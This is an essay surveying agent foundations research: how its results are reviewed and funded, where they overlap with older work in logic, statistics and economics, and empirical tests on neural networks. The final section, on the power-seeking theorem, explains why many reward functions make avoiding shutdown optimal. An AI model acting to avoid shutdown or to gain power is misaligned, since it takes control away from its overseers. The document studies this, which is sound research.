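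*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024*, by technicalities, Stag and colleagues, lists the field's research agendas so that readers can find their way around. A couple of hours per entry is enough to find out who is working on an agenda, but not to check a proof. Voters ranked the 2023 edition 46th, one place above Kosoy's account of her own agenda.

In 2021 Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret tried to bring something closer to peer review to the Alignment Forum. They asked readers to suggest posts, studied some of them together and published detailed assessments, including one of a research agenda by Demski. They wanted to find out whether researchers in such a varied field could give each other useful feedback. They completed only a few reviews, and the work depended on three volunteers.

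### A bet on MIRI's next review

After Open Philanthropy's critical assessment of MIRI in 2016, Gregory Lewis argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that MIRI probably wasn't doing much good research. He could hardly imagine a fairer hearing than the one MIRI had received. He also thought MIRI's explanation that its ideas were hard to convey made it seem "more like a mystical tradition than a research group".

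Lewis then bet Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, $1,000 at even odds, with the money going to a charity of the winner's choice. Shulman would win if Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI rated its research more favourably. He won in 2017 and gave the money to MIRI. Lewis accepted that MIRI was doing better than he had thought.

The bet's terms were clear and a third party decided the result, which is not true of most claims about the field's progress. But the bet was about a funder's opinion, and the first evaluation had been so poor that a better one was a low bar. The improvement also came largely from a single favourable review of logical induction.

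### Prizes

The AI Alignment Prize paid for work that people had already published or were about to publish. Slepnev gives the results of its fourth round in *Announcement*. Christiano funded the round, and Slepnev judged it with the writer Zvi Mowshowitz. They received ten entries in the second half of 2018 and awarded four prizes totaling $20,000. *Embedded Agency* shared first place with Turner's work on impact measures, and each won $7,500.

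The prize and the LessWrong vote therefore agreed about *Embedded Agency*, but they were not independent. Both drew on the same small community, and Slepnev had worked on decision theory of the kind the series discusses. The prize also had only ten entries, four of which won something. LessWrong has also paid cash prizes based on its own votes. *Prizes for the 2021 Review* reports that users with at least 1,000 karma got triple weight and that the top two posts earned $800 each. "Finite Factored Sets" and "Selection Theorems" also won prizes.

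ARC ran a more demanding contest in early 2022, offering up to $50,000 per proposal for ways to get an AI to reveal what it knows, even when people can't check the answer. ARC's researchers judged each entry by looking for a counterexample, a situation in which the method would fail. They received 197 proposals and paid out $274,000, mostly for ideas that were new or needed a new kind of counterexample, but nobody solved the problem. Although the judges had posed the problem themselves, contestants could examine a counterexample and argue with it, which isn't possible with a vote.

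A bounty on an exact conjecture depends even less on the judges' taste. In 2025, for example, Wentworth and Lorell offered $500 to anyone who could prove or disprove a conjecture about natural latents. Any correct proof or counterexample earns the money, though the people offering the bounty still decide which conjecture is worth paying for.

### Proceedings and a journal

The first regular peer review for this kind of work came from the ILIAD conference, which drew about 120 people to Berkeley in 2024. Gietelink Oldenziel and Riedel (2025), in *Proceedings of ILIAD*, describe how they published nine of its papers and what went wrong. They assigned reviews at random to people who had submitted papers, so reviewers often had to judge work outside their expertise. The process took more than eight months, and the organizers found it hard to apply a consistent standard.

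The organisers changed the rules for the 2025 conference and paid about $200 for a useful review and $400 for an excellent one, whether or not it was favourable. Reviewers were anonymous at first and discussed each paper privately with its author. For each accepted paper, one reviewer then wrote a public summary of its strengths and weaknesses, which appeared beside the author's abstract.

*An Alignment Journal* reprints Daniel Herrmann's summary for Demski's follow-up to *Understanding Trust*. The paper concerns updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the plan it would have chosen before seeing its evidence. Demski proves that in certain "fair" problems, an agent that expects to follow its own advice never strictly prefers to modify itself. Herrmann thought the definition of fairness might matter more than the theorems, because if decision theorists could agree on one, they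 could compare theories without presupposing the answer. But he warned that the theorems need strong assumptions, that readers hoping for new mathematics might find the proofs "anticlimactic", and that the framework suits updateless theories better than their rivals.

This is far more useful to an outsider than a place in a ranking, because it separates the value of the definitions from the difficulty of the proofs. Herrmann was well qualified but not a complete outsider, since he had co-written a paper with Garrabrant whose ideas Demski's framework draws on.

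The same organizers have since founded a permanent journal, *The Alignment Journal*, whose listed topics include agent foundations. To be accepted, a paper has to be correct, improve people's understanding of intelligent systems, and be the most valuable thing for at least some alignment researchers to read now. In autumn 2026 the journal was inviting selected papers and planned to open submissions to everyone in October. Researchers can volunteer to review, and the journal expects to pay reviewers roughly $500 to $2,000 per paper. It will typically invite at most one reviewer whom the author suggests.

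The journal also asks for negative results, including attempts at formalization that failed for a reason the author can explain. Garrabrant's false conjecture about counterfactuals, which MIRI mentioned only briefly in its review of 2015, might have qualified. Publishing such failures would help outsiders see how often the field's ideas survive, which they can't learn from lists of the best posts.

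Its senior editors include Kosoy and people from neuroscience, statistics and reinforcement learning. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, is an adviser. It therefore depends less on the field's own members than the LessWrong vote or the early prizes did. Christiano is also an adviser. He has funded a prize, founded ARC, advised Open Philanthropy on MIRI and helped invent reflective oracles, so several of these apparently separate judgements involve him.

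Exploratory work may still have trouble getting accepted. A commenter on *An Alignment Journal* would have submitted Yudkowsky's paper on timeless decision theory, a forerunner of MIRI's later theories. But they thought some other philosophical work was too speculative for a journal, even though it was the kind of investigation they hoped to see there. Riedel, one of the managing editors, worried that "even a slight perception of softness" could hurt a new journal in a field with disputed boundaries.

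## Agreement with earlier work: confirmation or reinvention

Several of the best-known results in agent foundations resemble older work in game theory, statistics or economics. If researchers who haven't read each other's work reach the same idea from different starting points, the idea is probably less arbitrary than it looked, as with Turing's and Church's definitions of computability. The agreement is no evidence of this if they started from the older work. A resemblance may also mean that researchers spent years rediscovering something already published.

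It helps to ask whether the researchers knew the earlier work, what they added to it, and whether people in the older field noticed. In 2016, Open Philanthropy's reviewer addressed some of these questions for the paper on proof-checking software. The reviewer called it "folklore" that a system can check its own proofs only in layers, and pointed out that Bruno Barras had already used very large sets for this. The reviewer credited Fallenstein and Kumar with adding the link to self-updating software and the first working machinery in a general-purpose logic.

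### Programs that read each other's code

Academics also reinvent earlier results. In the 1980s Preston McAfee and J. V. Howard each described a program that reads its opponent's code before playing a prisoner's dilemma, cooperates if that code is identical to its own, and otherwise defects. Moshe Tennenholtz arrived at the same result in 2004 while studying *program equilibrium*, a pair of programs where neither player would do better by submitting a different one. Two copies of this program are in equilibrium because anyone who submits something else faces defection.

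Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) cite all three in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* and call the program CliqueBot. Two CliqueBots defect against each other even if their code differs only by a comment. The paper's alternative, FairBot, cooperates if it finds a proof in ordinary arithmetic that its opponent will cooperate with it. No opponent can exploit FairBot as long as arithmetic proves only true statements.

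Two FairBots cooperate with each other thanks to Löb's theorem, the same theorem that had stopped MIRI's proof-based agents from trusting their successors. Each program seems to be waiting for the other, so you might expect both to find no proof and defect. Critch (2016) reports in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* that all of the dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists he had seen try to predict the outcome were wrong at first. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates", B be "the second FairBot cooperates", and □ mean "arithmetic proves".

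1. FairBot's design guarantees that □A → B and □B → A.
2. If arithmetic proves "A and B", it proves each separately. So □(A and B) → (A and B).
3. Arithmetic can prove step 2 itself. By Löb's theorem, it therefore proves "A and B".
4. Each program finds a proof that the other cooperates, so both cooperate.

The argument doesn't depend on how anyone wrote the programs. They can be in different languages and even search for proofs in somewhat different formal systems.

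FairBot also cooperates with a program that cooperates with everyone, although it would gain more by defecting. PrudentBot fixes this by also requiring a proof, in a slightly stronger system, that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects.

| Opponent | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| An exact copy | Cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| A copy with a comment added | Defects | Cooperates | Cooperates |
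| A program that always cooperates | Defects | Cooperates | Defects |
| A program that always defects | Defects | Defects | Defects |

These results are about programs that can search through proofs of any length. Barasz and colleagues asserted that bounded versions would work too, because logicians already knew bounded forms of Löb's theorem. Critch proved a form suitable for FairBot in 2016. But *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) still describes it as unclear whether existing logic covers bounded versions of all the 2014 programs, so the original assertion was at least premature.

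Simulation is an alternative to proof search, but if two programs simply simulate each other, the simulations never end. Caspar Oesterheld avoided this with a program that occasionally cooperates without simulating anything, and argued that his method needs less computation than searching for proofs. Critch and colleagues think a well-designed proof search can do better.

This case does well on all three questions. The researchers knew the earlier work and fixed a definite fault in it, and others have built on their work. In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) treat the work of Tennenholtz, Barasz and Critch as one line of research. They settle a question that Critch and colleagues left open, about FairBot's game against a program that cooperates unless it can prove its opponent will defect, and check the answer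 in the proof checker Lean. Their motive is AI safety, so their paper doesn't quite show that the older field has taken notice. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025), a paper on multi-agent learning, also goes through the FairBot argument.

### Logical induction and defensive forecasting

Garrabrant and colleagues credited several precursors of logical induction besides Ramsey and de Finetti. They said their method bears "heavy resemblance" to work by Alina Beygelzimer, John Langford and David Pennock, who in 2012 used a prediction market as a learning algorithm. But their long reference list omits Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk's game-theoretic probability, which may be the closest precursor. Shafer and Vovk rebuilt probability theory on betting. You test a forecaster by letting a gambler bet at the forecaster's odds without ever going into debt, and you count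 the forecasts as bad if the gambler gets rich.

In 2005 Vovk, Takemura and Shafer turned this test into a way of making forecasts, in *Defensive Forecasting*. In each round the gambler announces how many shares S(p) to buy at each possible price p, with negative numbers for sales. S has to be continuous. The forecaster then picks p, the event happens (y = 1) or doesn't (y = 0), and the gambler gains

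S(p) × (y − p).

If S(p) is zero at some price, the forecaster picks that price and the gambler doesn't bet. If the gambler would buy at every price, the forecaster picks $1, and a share that costs $1 can't make a profit. If the gambler would sell at every price, the forecaster picks $0. So the gambler's capital never grows, whatever the outcome.

Logical induction sets its prices in much the same way. Because it prices many statements at once, it needs Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, whereas a single price needs only the fact that a continuous curve can't go from positive to negative without crossing zero. Both theories also address the same paradox. Philip Dawid had described a sequence in which the event happens exactly when the forecast is below 0.5, which makes any forecaster look badly calibrated. Vovk and colleagues answered that their forecasts approach 0.5, and that a bettor whose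 bets vary continuously with the forecast can't tell which side of 0.5 the forecasts are on. Garrabrant's group gives the same answer for a statement that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents.

The existence theorem for logical inductors therefore looks less surprising beside the three-line proof from 2005. Garrabrant's group still added a great deal. In defensive forecasting, the outcome arrives right after each forecast, while a logical inductor has to price statements that may be settled much later or never, and its prices have to respect the logical relations between them. The 2005 paper has no counterpart to the theorems on coherence and self-trust.

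The older approach is much faster, however. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) surveys versions that need little computation per forecast and whose average error after T forecasts is at most a constant divided by √T. Nobody has a comparable guarantee for logical induction.

Vanessa Kosoy, whom Garrabrant's group had thanked for comments, noticed the connection within a year. Her *Forecasting using incomplete models* (2017) generalizes logical inductors and mentions that others had studied similar ideas under the name defensive forecasting. Defensive forecasting has forgotten precursors too, and *Predictions as statements and decisions* relates its central result to one of them, a lemma by Leonid Levin. Researchers in defensive forecasting seem to have shown less interest in logical induction. Perdomo and Recht's opening history of the method starts with Abraham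 Wald in 1945 and doesn't mention it.

If Garrabrant's group arrived at continuous betting independently, the match with earlier work supports the idea that it is a good way to handle self-reference. But the group deserves credit mainly for extending that idea to logic.

### Infra-Bayesianism and imprecise probability

Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020, for agents whose world is too complicated for any of their hypotheses to describe exactly. Like the older theory of *imprecise probability*, it replaces a single probability distribution with a set of them, C. The lower probability of an event A is the smallest probability that any member of C gives it:

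P(A) = min p(A), over all p in C.

In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler gave axioms under which a person chooses the action a with the best worst case, a rule called *maxmin expected utility*:

max over a of [min over p in C of E_p(utility of a)].

Suppose an urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. A bet on red wins with probability 1/3. A bet on black might have no chance of winning, so the rule prefers red. But it also prefers "black or yellow", which wins with probability 2/3, to "red or yellow", which might win with probability only 1/3. Many people choose this way, although no single probability for black justifies both choices.

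The rule can make an agent abandon its own plan when it learns something. Suppose you hold a ticket that wins on yellow and can add one more colour. You plan to add black, which guarantees a 2/3 chance of winning. Then someone draws a ball and tells you it isn't yellow. If you update each distribution in the set separately, your worst-case chance of winning is now 0 with black and 1/3 with red, so you add red. Following this policy leaves you with "red or yellow", the ticket you had wanted to avoid.

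Infra-Bayesianism prevents this by replacing each distribution with a pair (m, b). Here m assigns weights that need not add up to 1, and b is a number that is never negative. The value of a payoff f is

E(f) = min over (m, b) of [m(f) + b].

When the agent learns that the ball isn't yellow, m keeps its weights on red and black, and b records what the agent would have won on yellow. If k of the 90 balls are black, adding black to the bet is worth k/90 + (60 − k)/90, which is always 2/3. Adding red is worth 30/90 + (60 − k)/90, which can be as low as 1/3, so the agent sticks to its plan to add black.

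Economists already knew about this problem and had their own remedies. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider, for example, restricted which sets of distributions an agent may use. The learning theory is therefore the clearer addition. Gilboa and Schmeidler took the set C as given, while Kosoy asks how well an agent can do when it has to learn which set it faces.

In her *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024), an agent repeatedly chooses among slot machines. Each machine a has its own set of possible payoff distributions C_a, and an adversary may pick a different member of the set every round. If one machine's average payoff can be anywhere from 40 to 60 cents and another's is always 45, the second has the better guarantee. The agent doesn't know the sets in advance. Its *regret* after N rounds is

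N × v − (expected total reward), where v = max over a of [min over p in C_a of E_p(reward)].

Kosoy proves upper bounds on how fast regret can grow for certain families of sets. When regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds N, the agent's average reward eventually reaches at least what it could have guaranteed if it had known the sets from the start.

Kosoy clearly knew the older field by then, since her title uses its word "imprecise". Her academic adviser was the learning theorist Shai Shalev-Shwartz, and Shay Moran, also a learning theorist, made suggestions for her later paper *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025). The earlier paper appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025 and the later one at the Conference on Learning Theory in 2026, according to the references in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026). Reviewers there were well placed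 to notice if she had rebuilt something learning theory already had. Publication is weaker evidence about the ideas taken from economics, which those reviewers were less likely to know, and it doesn't show that the theory helps with alignment.

### Natural latents and common information

John Wentworth and David Lorell's *natural latents* are meant to explain when two minds must share a concept. Suppose X₁ and X₂ are two parts of the world, such as the detailed states of two distant regions of a gas. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) define a variable Λ as a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

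- **Mediation:** given Λ, X₁ and X₂ are independent.
- **Redundancy:** X₁ alone determines Λ, and so does X₂ alone.

The temperature of the gas approximately meets both conditions. You can measure it in either region, and once you know it, the details of one region give you almost no further information about the other.

Their main theorem is that any variable that meets the mediation condition determines every variable that meets the redundancy condition. The exact case has a short proof. If Λ mediates and Λ′ is redundant, we can compute Λ′ from X₁ alone or from X₂ alone, which are independent given Λ. Λ′ is therefore independent of itself given Λ, which is possible only if it has a single value for each value of Λ.

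Suppose Alice and Bob make the same predictions about X₁ and X₂ but explain them with different hidden variables, both of which mediate. If Alice's variable is a natural latent, it must be a function of Bob's, so she can translate her concept into his terms. Only a natural latent guarantees this, because Bob might use X₁ or X₂ itself as his hidden variable, so Alice's variable has to be computable from either one.

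The theorem also holds approximately. Suppose someone flips a coin of unknown bias in two batches of 1,000 and notes which side came up more often in each. The two batches usually agree, and knowing the second leaves only 0.058 bits of uncertainty, on average, about which side came up more often in the first. By the theorem, knowing the coin's bias leaves at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about that result.

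Information theorists studied both conditions in the 1970s. Peter Gács and János Körner asked how much of the same information one can compute from either X₁ or X₂ alone, which is redundancy. Aaron Wyner asked how little information a variable can carry and still make X₁ and X₂ independent given that variable, which is mediation. An exact natural latent exists only when the two amounts are equal. Natural latents are also closely related to the *minimal sufficient statistic*, a summary that keeps all the information in the data about some unknown quantity and that one can compute from any other such summary.

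Gács and Körner also showed that their kind of common information is often far smaller than the statistical dependence between two variables. If two sensors each report a coin toss wrongly 1% of the time, they agree 98% of the time, yet neither report determines anything about the other with certainty, so their exact common information is zero. The toss is still a good approximate natural latent, because either report leaves only about 0.08 bits of uncertainty about it. Wentworth and Lorell's error bounds therefore matter more than their exact theorem, much of which follows easily from the older work.

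Their paper has five references, and none is about common information or sufficient statistics. Wentworth knew about sufficient statistics, since his earlier theory generalized a classic theorem on them. In a 2023 critique of that theory, Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner had already complained that he engaged too little with existing research. They also found that several central claims lacked proofs, the mathematics was often imprecise, and there were few experiments.

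The 2025 paper addresses some of this with exact definitions, complete proofs and explicit error bounds, but it doesn't prove that a trained network will contain natural latents. Wentworth and Lorell say only that we should "intuitively expect" systems with limited capacity to use them. Ignoring the older literature also makes the bounds less likely to improve, because information theorists are best placed to improve them and are less likely to come across a paper that doesn't cite their work.

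### Agreement among colleagues

Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* (2025) starts from a different problem, which is how to store information about many variables in labelled pieces so that someone with a question about a few of them has to read as little as possible. Roughly, Eisenstat proves that two people who both do this nearly as well as possible will end up with corresponding pieces. This is close to what Wentworth and Lorell prove about translating concepts.

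Garrabrant argued that MIRI's three groups and Wentworth shared a target. He thought they had converged on agency because it is a natural topic, not because each group had passed its ideas on.

Garrabrant's own account of *Embedded Agency* suggests otherwise. He said he started from the topics MIRI was already working on, most of which came from the previous group, and looked for the reason someone would care about them. He also thought Wentworth saw *Embedded Agency* as especially close to Wentworth's own agenda. So Garrabrant's group had studied its predecessors' work, and Wentworth apparently knew the work of Garrabrant's group. Wentworth also said he would probably have followed a path more like MIRI's if he had thought self-reference was the main obstacle.

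Condensation and natural latents aren't fully independent either. Eisenstat had worked with Garrabrant at MIRI, and by 2021 Garrabrant had described abstraction as a focus he shared with Wentworth.

Agreement is weaker evidence when researchers have read the same work, because they are then likely to agree even if an idea is wrong. To use invented numbers, suppose any two researchers have a 50% chance of reaching the same definition if it is a natural one. If it is arbitrary, the chance is 2% for strangers and 30% for colleagues who read the same posts. Agreement between strangers then multiplies the odds that the definition is natural by 25, while agreement between colleagues multiplies them by less than 2.

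By this reasoning, the overlap with Gács, Körner and Wyner may be better evidence for natural latents than the overlap with condensation. They were studying how to transmit and store data, decades before anyone applied the idea to AI. Wentworth and Lorell do not cite their work, and if they reached the same two conditions without having read it, the agreement is more informative.

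## Tests, use by others and disputes over which results will last

Correctly predicting something about a system that nobody built to fit the theory is better evidence than agreement between two theorists, who can both be wrong about real systems. When Nate Showell asked Altair for such predictions in 2025, Altair had none yet, but two groups of researchers had already published some.

### Belief states inside language models

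The first group studied how to predict a machine whose inner state is hidden. Suppose a machine repeatedly emits a 0, then a 1, then a random digit that is either 0 or 1 with equal chance. An observer who joins partway through doesn't know where in the cycle the machine is. If the first two digits are 01, the next one must be the random digit. If they are 10, the next one is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. Either way, the next digit is a 0 half the time. But the digit after that is certain to be a 0 after 01 and has a 25% chance of being a 0 after 10.

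A good predictor therefore has to remember more than its next guess. It needs a *belief state*, which is the probability of each hidden state given everything it has seen. Let η be the list of these probabilities, and let T⁽ˣ⁾ be the table of chances that the machine emits x while moving from one hidden state to another. Seeing x changes the belief state to

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (the sum of the entries of ηT⁽ˣ⁾).

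If a machine has three hidden states, every belief state is a point in a triangle, and each corner represents certainty that the machine is in a particular state. For a machine called Mess3, the possible belief states form a fractal, a pattern that repeats at smaller and smaller scales.

In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) predicted that this fractal would appear inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's language models, trained on Mess3's output. Its only input was the letters A, B and C. Its residual stream, which carries information from layer to layer, held 64 numbers at each position. The researchers used linear regression to look for a flat, two-dimensional slice of this 64-dimensional space that matched the belief states, and they found the fractal. A slice fitted to 20% of the data also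 worked on the other 80%. When they shuffled which belief state went with which input, the pattern collapsed.

The Mess3 test can't show that the network tracks more than its prediction of the next letter, because the probabilities of the next letter determine the belief state. The second test used a machine that emits two random bits and then a third that shows whether they differ. It has 36 belief states, and many of them give the same prediction for the next bit. Distances between the network's internal representations closely matched distances between belief states (an R² of 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match), but matched distances between next-bit predictions much less well (0.31). In this test, the belief states showed up only when the researchers combined all the network's layers.

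The prediction could have failed, because the theory of optimal prediction didn't guarantee that trained networks would represent belief states in this linear way. Someone had built a transformer by hand that solves the second task perfectly without doing so.

These machines had only three to five hidden states, and Wentworth and Lorell wrote in *Why would belief states have a fractal structure* that the "theory-practice gap here looks substantial". Later work has narrowed the gap. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) explains how a transformer's attention mechanism builds the pattern. In *Transformers learn factored representations* (2026), Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues trained networks on five independent processes whose outputs they merged into single symbols. Tracking all combinations of hidden states would take 242 dimensions,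 while tracking each process separately takes 10. The networks ended up using about 10, and larger networks with room for all 242 gave similar results.

The most important follow-up, *Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (Balcells, Lee and colleagues, 2026), tested six open models that other people had trained on ordinary text. The researchers gave the models long strings of letters generated by 40 hidden-state machines, most of them newly invented. The models learned to predict the letters from the prompt alone, and the researchers could read the belief states from the models' internal activity, with R² values between 0.83 and 0.99. These scores overstate the result, because the method also scored surprisingly well on strings with only short-range patterns. But when the researchers replaced one belief state with another inside a model, its predictions shifted to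 fit the new one, and inserting a random belief state had no such effect.

It is much less clear whether models do this with ordinary language. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) searched Google's Gemma-2-9B for similar structures as it processed web text. Five of 13 candidates passed the main test, which required a mixture of several features to predict the next word better than any single feature. None of three random comparison groups passed. But attempts to steer the model's writing worked about as well with the random groups as with most of the candidates, and Levinson calls the findings preliminary.

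Agent foundations deserves only a little credit for this. The theory comes from computational mechanics, which Filan (2024) describes as "a sub-field of physics" in *36*, an interview with Adam Shai and Paul Riechers. The 2024 paper doesn't cite any of MIRI's work. But people and money from AI safety brought the theory to neural networks, and one co-author, Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, helps organize the ILIAD conference. The work is still relevant to the dispute between Altair and his critics, because it shows that a theory of ideal reasoning can make detailed, testable predictions about networks that nobody designed to follow it.

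### World models in capable agents

The second line of work concerns what an agent has to know to perform well. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published the "good regulator theorem". It shows much less than its common interpretation, that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it. The "model" in the theorem could be a rule that prescribes the same action in every situation.

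In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved a result closer to the popular reading. If an agent keeps making good decisions under a large enough range of changes to its environment, its decisions contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of that environment.

The proof relies on finding the points at which the agent's decision changes. Suppose a perfect doctor treats a patient whenever the chance of a certain disease is above 50%. The doctor is told that an accident has given the disease to a randomly chosen fraction q of the patients on a ward. If the doctor starts treating people at q = 37.5%, the disease must normally affect 20% of patients, because 0.375 + 0.625 × 0.2 = 0.5. Asking similar questions about other variables reveals which of them affect which.

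Richens and Everitt tested this in 1,000 simulated environments, each with two hidden variables. The reconstructed models became less accurate as the agent's decisions got worse. Their theorem applies only if the agent can cope with changes to every variable in the environment and its decisions don't alter the environment.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, turned to agents that act on their surroundings and pursue goals with up to n steps. Let P be the true probability that an action leads to a given result, and let δ be the largest fraction by which the agent's chance of success falls short of the best possible. From the agent's choices alone, one can estimate P with an error of at most

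√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

The method estimates the probability that an action works by offering an agent a choice of goals, such as making the action work at most ten times in fifty tries or more than ten times, and varying the number to see where its choice flips. If the true probability is 50% and the agent is perfect at goals with 51 steps, the estimate is within 10 percentage points. If the agent succeeds only half as often as it could, the estimate is still within about 14 points. The method doesn't work for agents that care only about the next step, because they can choose perfectly without knowing these probabilities.

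Experiments can show whether the method works when the theorem's assumptions fail, though they can't refute a correct proof. The researchers trained an agent in a random world with 20 states. It failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to it. The method still recovered a good model of the world, and the average error shrank with longer goals at about the rate expected from the theorem. The world was very small, and nobody has yet extracted a model this way from a leading AI system.

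*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, though with a less accurate estimate, and to agents that see only part of their world. It also points out a weakness in the original proof, whose goals only require an agent to judge which of two events is likelier when it moves at random, not to move intelligently through the world. An agent could be very capable in the ordinary sense and still be poor at these judgments, and the theorem would then imply little about it.

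Agent foundations has a somewhat better claim to credit here. Both papers come from Google DeepMind and build on Judea Pearl's causal models and on reinforcement learning, but they also cite Wentworth's 2021 discussion of what is wrong with the good regulator theorem. Their proofs don't depend on anything Wentworth proved. The influence has since gone both ways. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) describes its results as "selection theorems", Wentworth's name for theorems about what successful agents must be like. It cites both DeepMind papers and a 2026 paper on world models by Alfred Harwood, Jose Faustino and Altair.

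### Functional decision theory

The best-known result in MIRI's decision theory is a rule for choosing that Yudkowsky and Soares proposed in *Functional Decision Theory* (2017). Under this rule, an agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks, "Which output of this very function would yield the best outcome?" They argue for the rule using cases that include Newcomb's problem and its medical version.

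In another case, Parfit's hitchhiker, functional decision theory does better than both causal and evidential decision theory. You are dying in the desert, and a driver offers to take you to town if you will pay $1,000 on arrival. The driver can read faces and predicts correctly 99% of the time whether you will pay. Once you reach town, paying gains you nothing. Causal reasoners therefore refuse to pay, and so do evidential reasoners, because they already know they are safe. The driver usually foresees this and leaves them behind. If your life is worth $1 million to you, a refuser can expect 1% of that, or $10,000. A functional decision theorist pays, because the driver's prediction depends on the same function as the payment. The expected value is then 99% of $999,000, or about $989,000.

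Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher at the University of Edinburgh, refereed the paper on functional decision theory for a journal and recommended major revisions. The editors rejected it, and Schwarz published his objections in 2018. In one of his examples, you are deciding whether to have children, which you know would make you miserable. Your father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If following the theory meant not having children, you would probably not exist, so under the theory you should have them. But you already exist, and someone in your position who followed causal decision theory would be happier.

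William MacAskill gave a starker example in 2019. You must take one of two boxes. Taking the right-hand box costs $100, and the left-hand box contains a bomb you can see. A predictor put the bomb there because it expected you to take the right-hand box, and it errs once in a trillion trillion cases. Functional decision theory recommends the left-hand box, which means burning to death to save $100. MacAskill also argued that there may be no fact about whether two physical processes compute the same function, although the theory's advice depends on it.

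Defenders answer that people who would take the left box almost never find a bomb in it, so they save $100 nearly every time. The same reasoning favours paying the driver, and someone who accepts it once in town but rejects it in front of the bomb needs to explain the difference. Critics mainly argue that a decision theory should guide your choice in the situation you are actually in. More examples are unlikely to settle this, because the two sides disagree about how to judge them.

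Soares and the philosopher Benjamin Levinstein defended functional decision theory in "Cheating Death in Damascus", which the *Journal of Philosophy* published in 2020. Other researchers have also taken it up. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) applies it to evolution. *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) redescribes it as causal decision theory with two changes. The agent chooses a rule instead of a single action, and it uses logical instead of physical causes. Much of the theory's advantage can come from the first change alone. In a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, a causal reasoner that commits to a rule in advance also leaves the smaller prize. The second change still needs a formal theory of logical causality, and finding one is the unsolved problem of counterfactuals.

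People still discuss functional decision theory, and its arithmetic in cases like Parfit's hitchhiker is correct, but the theory is not yet complete enough to program.

### Do capable agents maximize expected utility?

Many arguments about advanced AI assume that a capable agent will act as if it were maximizing the expected value of some utility function. The usual argument for this is that any other agent will waste resources. Suppose someone prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries and cherries to apples, and will pay a cent to swap a fruit for one they prefer. A trader can lead them through this cycle of swaps indefinitely, collecting three cents each time, in what is called a *money pump*.

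People in AI safety had often cited theorems as proof that any agent that can't be represented as maximizing expected utility is liable to follow a strategy that is worse than another available one. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Elliott Thornley argues that no such theorems exist. For example, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem shows that preferences that satisfy certain axioms can be represented by a utility function, but not that an agent that violates those axioms will lose anything.

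The most disputed axiom is completeness, which Thornley's own shutdown proposal gives up. Money pumps exist for incomplete preferences too. Suppose an agent has no preference between a job in Paris and a job in Rome, even if the Paris job comes with a small bonus. If it holds the Paris offer with the bonus, it might swap this for Rome and then swap Rome for Paris without the bonus, which is worse than what it started with. Thornley answers that the agent can avoid the loss by never accepting anything worse than an option it has already turned down. It would then refuse the second swap, and its preferences could stay incomplete.

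Some readers of *There are no coherence theorems* objected mainly to its definition of a coherence theorem. Under a looser definition, a coherence theorem is any proof that an agent must have some kind of consistency if it avoids some kind of obvious mistake, and several theorems fit that description. One comment argued that the post needed a stronger case against completeness itself. In the most substantial reply, Wentworth and Lorell compared an agent with incomplete preferences to a committee whose members can each veto a trade. If the members expect many trades, they can all gain by giving up some vetoes in return for others, and the committee then behaves more like a single maximizer. This gives such an agent a reason to change, but whether it would do so depends on whether it can make such agreements with itself.

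Rohin Shah had raised a different problem in 2018, which is that any behaviour maximizes some utility function if the function can assign values to entire histories of the world. A robot that only twitches is coherent if its utility function rewards twitching. The usual reply is that the coherence argument does rule out some behaviour when the agent's preferences concern something narrower, such as money or the final state of the world. That is right, but anyone who relies on it has to show that the AI systems in question have such preferences.

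Richens and colleagues avoid the dispute by assuming only that an agent is competent at its goals, because current AI systems don't satisfy the standard rationality axioms. They also note that one can attribute beliefs and a utility function even to an agent that acts at random, much as Shah could with the twitching robot.

The theorems people cited are still true, but researchers now disagree about whether their assumptions apply to capable AI. Thornley's criticism made it much harder to cite the theorems as if they settled the matter.

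### Power-seeking

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to prove another common claim about advanced AI, that agents with a wide range of goals will tend to seek power. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019, published at NeurIPS in 2021) shows that in environments with certain symmetries, most reward functions make it optimal to keep more options open.

Suppose an agent can go left, where it gets shut down, or right, where it can choose between two rooms. There are six ways to assign the rewards 1, 2 and 3 to shutdown and the two rooms, and in four of them the largest reward is on the right. So going right is optimal for two thirds of these reward functions, and the fraction rises with the number of rooms. The theorem generalizes this way of counting, so it doesn't depend on one particular way of choosing rewards at random.

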